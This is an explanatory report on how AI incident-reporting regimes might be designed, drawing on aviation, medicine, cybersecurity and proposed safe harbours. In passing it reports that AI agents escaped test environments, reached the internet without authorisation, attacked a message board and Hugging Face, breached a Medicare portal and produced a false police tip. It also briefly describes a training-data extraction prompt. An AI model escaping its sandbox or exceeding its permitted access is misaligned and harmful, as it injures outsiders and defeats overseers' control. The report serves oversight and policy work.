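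Cars and medical devices also have regulators that can act on the reports they receive. NHTSA can question a company, open an investigation and order a recall, whereas California's emergency office lacks comparable powers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing agencies may already have the authority to address some of the harms that reports reveal. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order companies to file special reports, so it might be able to issue a standing order to AI developers without waiting for Congress. To act on those reports, it would have to rely on consumer protection law, which may not cover an agent that harms a stranger's website during a test.

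## Voluntary reports and near misses

Most incident-reporting laws apply only after someone is hurt or something is damaged. Many safety-critical industries also collect reports of near misses, usually through voluntary schemes that promise some leniency to the people who report. AI researchers most often recommend the American aviation scheme as a model. US officials and AI companies have started to set up voluntary channels, but nobody has settled what protection a company gets for using them.

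### What a near miss can teach

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. The near miss had revealed that pilots and controllers disagreed about who was responsible for keeping the aircraft high enough, and that disagreement caused the crash.

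Near misses are also much more common than disasters. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. The study covers only incidents that staff reported, so the true proportions may be different. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers came to treat this as a fixed ratio. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, looked for Heinrich's original data and reported in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that he could not find it. In medicine, the ratio varies widely, with a 2000 review by Paul Barach and Stephen Small putting it at anywhere from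 3 to 300 near misses per harmful event.

The dispute matters because a fixed ratio would let a company prevent disasters by reducing its minor incidents. Wei and Heim cite research in which fewer near misses were accompanied by fewer harmful events, but reducing one can reduce the other only if they have the same causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Preventing falls and cut hands does little to prevent such explosions, but an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of them.

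An AI company could make the same mistake by counting agents that fill in the wrong web form and assuming that the total predicts serious break-ins. OpenAI's warnings of May and June 2026 were more like the United near miss, because they involved the same kinds of server and message board as the July attack. Near misses are most useful when someone reads each one and asks which weakness it reveals.

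### How the aviation system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to invite confidential safety reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could ground them. It soon handed the work to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of the cabin crew describes an event on a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
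2. NASA's analysts, who are experienced aviation staff, read the report. They may phone the reporter with questions.
3. They stamp the strip with the date and return it as proof of the report. They then remove names, airlines and other identifying details from the file.
4. If the report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order anyone to act.
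5. Many of the anonymised reports go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, retells some of them for other crews.

Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA cannot use the pilot's report as evidence, but it can still bring a case based on the controller's account and find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip, and the FAA will waive the fine or suspension if four conditions are met:

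- The pilot broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when he or she learned of it or should have.

Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them on with the names attached, so the immunity mainly covers events in which nobody was badly hurt.

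Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports and has provided information that no other source had. In recent years, it has received about 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports on a problem as a measure of how common the problem is. The number is only a minimum, and the immunity probably skews it, since pilots have the most to gain from reporting mistakes that somebody else saw.

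Copying the system has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar one, which NASA also runs, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. These developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share even basic facts about their models. The FAA runs other voluntary programmes jointly with trade unions, but unions barely exist in the AI industry.

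Anonymity would also be harder to preserve. A report of straying from an assigned altitude could have come from any of thousands of American pilots flying that day, but anyone who read an anonymised account of 700 agents organising an attack on a message board would know that it came from OpenAI. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose, so an equivalent scheme would have to protect them from dismissal or lawsuits.

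### How much voluntary reporting misses

Medicine has the best estimates of under-reporting. Doctors in many countries can report a suspected side effect of a drug to a national authority. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared such reports with more thorough counts. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

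The range of under-reporting rates is as much of a problem as the median. For every 100 reports an authority receives, there are about 560 actual cases if 82% go unreported and 5,000 if 98% do.

Some fields record a far larger share of their incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's records. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports. Reporting is also more likely because a bird strike often leaves a mark and the pilot is rarely to blame.

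AI incidents are probably more like drug reactions, because somebody has to suspect the AI system before reporting it, and the Philadelphia police had no reason to suspect one. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. If there were 1,000 escapes and the public knew of 50, the under-reporting rate would be 95%, about the same as for drugs. But the researchers were guessing, and nobody has measured under-reporting of AI incidents the way Hazell and Shakir's 37 studies measured it for drug reactions.

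### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system down into seven choices. The nine industries they studied were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

| Choice | Options | What other fields suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems manage both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, staff, companies or outsiders; to a company, a regulator or another body | In a European survey, consumers took 81% of product problems to the seller and 10% to a government agency |
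| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Most systems do not handle both safety and rights |
| How far the danger got | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm often go into the same system |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory rules usually cover only serious harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Some people fear exposure even in anonymous systems |
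| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | 22 US agencies have at least 45 cyber reporting rules, which makes the data hard to combine |

The choice of goal largely settles the other design choices, which explains why designers rarely combine learning with punishment. To punish a company, a regulator needs names, a legal duty to report and the power to investigate. Learning from voluntary reports is easier when the recipient cannot punish the people who file them and conceals who they are. Wei and Heim add that regulators may not want many reports, since a long list of failures can make the regulator look bad.

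Reporting systems backed by punishment can also work. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The laws reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole. Mandatory systems thus depend heavily on how lawmakers word the duty, and less than voluntary ones on whether people trust the recipient.

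### A hybrid of three channels

If no single system can do everything, a government could run several. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, make this case for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They propose three channels:

- **Mandatory reports** from companies, covering incidents defined by law.
- **Voluntary reports** from individuals and organisations, covering incidents outside the mandatory rules.
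- **Citizen reports** from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

Their main example of the danger of relying on voluntary reports alone is healthcare, where doing so left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that analysts could not compare. They want a central authority to set a minimum list of facts that every channel must record, and other agencies could add to that list. An independent board would investigate the most serious cases.

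Officials could also check the three channels against one another. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to file a mandatory report, an engineer who saw the agent's log might have filed a voluntary one, and anyone who noticed something odd on the portal could have filed a citizen report. If the engineer's report arrived and OpenAI's didn't, an official would know to ask why. But this works only if officials are allowed to start an investigation from a voluntary report, and people may then stop filing them. Dixon and Frase's common list of facts would make the reports easier to match but would not solve that problem.

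GovAI wants the mandatory regimes to include near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels usually suit near misses better. It fears that broad legal duties would send officials too many trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would also have less to report if the mandatory regimes left near misses out. The events of 2026 count against relying on goodwill alone, since no published account suggests that OpenAI told outsiders about the message board before the July attack.

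*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a more selective rule for which near misses companies must report. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it.

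If a developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet during tests, a single unauthorised connection would be reportable, but a thousand harmless formatting errors would not. A developer could avoid reporting by making few or vague claims, so an official would have to review the case before release. The proposal also covers only models meant for release, and would need to be extended to research prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

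### Washington's voluntary channels

The guidance NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 is the US government's most detailed attempt so far to collect reports of control incidents. It defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A control incident does not require a victim, so an agent that reaches the internet without permission and does nothing there has probably already caused one. A near miss would be an agent that found a way to reach the internet but was stopped by an alarm.

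The agencies' definition covers more than hacking, including agents that move physical machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions. The agencies advise companies to decide in advance how to score the severity of incidents and near misses, and to set up a channel for affected outsiders to report problems. Hugging Face could have used such a channel to ask each major developer whether the attacking agents were theirs.

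Three of the ten recommended practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for reporting incidents and near misses to all three agencies. None of the three regulates AI developers, so they are in much the same position as NASA. However, voluntary guidance cannot stop a court or another agency from demanding copies of the reports a company sends them.

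The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, is setting up a second channel. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the group has formally adopted its charter. Hoefer reports that the group put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's tone is less forgiving than the aviation system's. It has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

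Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports at the AI task force's 12 November meeting, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The task force also discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The published summary did not mention similar protection for AI developers, who might reasonably conclude that they are expected to report incidents to the government and accept the legal risk.

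### What developers tell one another

A report to the government may take months to reach other companies that could use it. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share some safety information directly with each other. The Forum lists six companies in the first stage: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

They may share three kinds of information: exploitable flaws, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards; threats, such as a group trying to steal a model; and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act on its own. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or incident response plans. These limits are meant to protect trade secrets and keep the sharing within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

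The forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't say how many items were shared or give examples of what changed. The wrongly connected tests of 2026 would be a good way to judge the agreement. Google and Anthropic, both members, had such tests, but it is not publicly known whether either used the agreement to warn the other.

The arrangement also leaves out everyone who has not signed, including smaller developers and outside researchers. The forum plans to admit more companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

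### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Outsiders often find weaknesses before anyone has been harmed. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Wei and Heim would call this flaw an issue rather than an incident.

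Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that AI has no dependable route for such reports, whereas software security has had one for decades. They recommend three changes:

- Researchers should file standard reports that identify the affected systems and explain how to reproduce the flaw, and should follow agreed rules while testing.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only security holes, and should promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules.
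- A coordination centre should pass each report to every company that may have the same flaw.

The last change responds to the difficulty of reporting one flaw to several companies. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on competitors' models too, and a researcher may not know whom to contact at each company. Some researchers also fear that a developer will close their accounts, because its terms of service may forbid the tests that reveal flaws.

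Unlike most incident records, flaw reports can include a failure rate that others can check. A researcher can try a prompt 200 times, see it trigger the flaw 30 times, and report a rate of 15%. Another team can repeat the test after the developer claims to have fixed the problem. But the rate applies only to that prompt and does not show how many real users will run into the flaw.

Publishing a flaw also helps attackers until the developer fixes it. In ordinary software, researchers can usually wait for a patch before publishing. Wei and Heim point out that unsafe behaviour in AI models is probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself, so the flaw may remain after a 90-day delay. For the most dangerous flaws, a coordination centre might have to give developers the full details while publishing very little.

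### What a safe harbour should cover

Fear of legal consequences is one of the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Safe harbours are meant to reduce this fear, but they differ widely in what they protect.

| Safe harbour | Who gets it | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
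|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Individual staff | FAA fines and suspensions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Hospitals and doctors | Use in court of reports sent to an approved safety organisation | Patients' medical records |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies | Lawsuits over monitoring their networks and sharing threat data | Liability for poor security |
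| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Outside researchers | Lawsuits and closed accounts | Testing that breaks the agreed rules |

A presidential memo of 7 December 2026 may lead to a broader voluntary reporting scheme. It gives federal agencies a year to encourage companies to report cyber incidents that they have no duty to disclose (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). A company that reported an incident could gain protection from the resulting legal exposure, but would still have to fix the weakness. An agency can promise leniency in its own enforcement, but stopping victims from suing would normally take an act of Congress. It is also unclear whether an AI developer could use the scheme if its own agent did the hacking.

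The older protection, under a 2015 law, was in doubt when the memo appeared. Reuters reported in November that the law would expire in December, whereas Stan reports that its protections had already lapsed in January.

Critics worry that safe harbours shield negligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint about AI companies' wish for a general liability shield, calling it "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A reporting safe harbour is narrower, but it can have the same effect if it reduces what a company pays for the harm.

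Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a damaging incident from 20% to 5%. Each incident costs the developer $10 million in damages, or $5 million if it reports promptly and the safe harbour halves its liability.

| Average yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| Liability halved | $1 million | $1.25 million |

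Under full liability, the developer saves money by installing the safeguard, but with the safe harbour it saves money by leaving the safeguard out and reporting the resulting incidents. The government would get more reports, but incidents would also quadruple.

The aviation system mostly avoids depriving victims of evidence by excluding accidents. Nobody can sue over a near miss that harmed no one, so protecting the report doesn't disadvantage victims. For incidents that did cause harm, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 offers a model, since it protects the report but leaves medical records available to victims.

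Aviation's other conditions would need more adjustment. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so it would have met a ten-day deadline that started at discovery. It might have missed a deadline that started when it should have known about the tip, which had been in its logs since July. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach and would have missed either deadline.

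Requiring a clean record for five years makes sense for a pilot, but a developer that runs millions of agents would lose its protection almost at once and have little reason to keep reporting. A lawmaker could instead withdraw protection when a developer reports a failure, doesn't try to fix it, and then repeats it. Someone would have to decide what counts as the same failure. Before the July attack, for example, OpenAI closed the holes it knew of, but its agents got out by another route.
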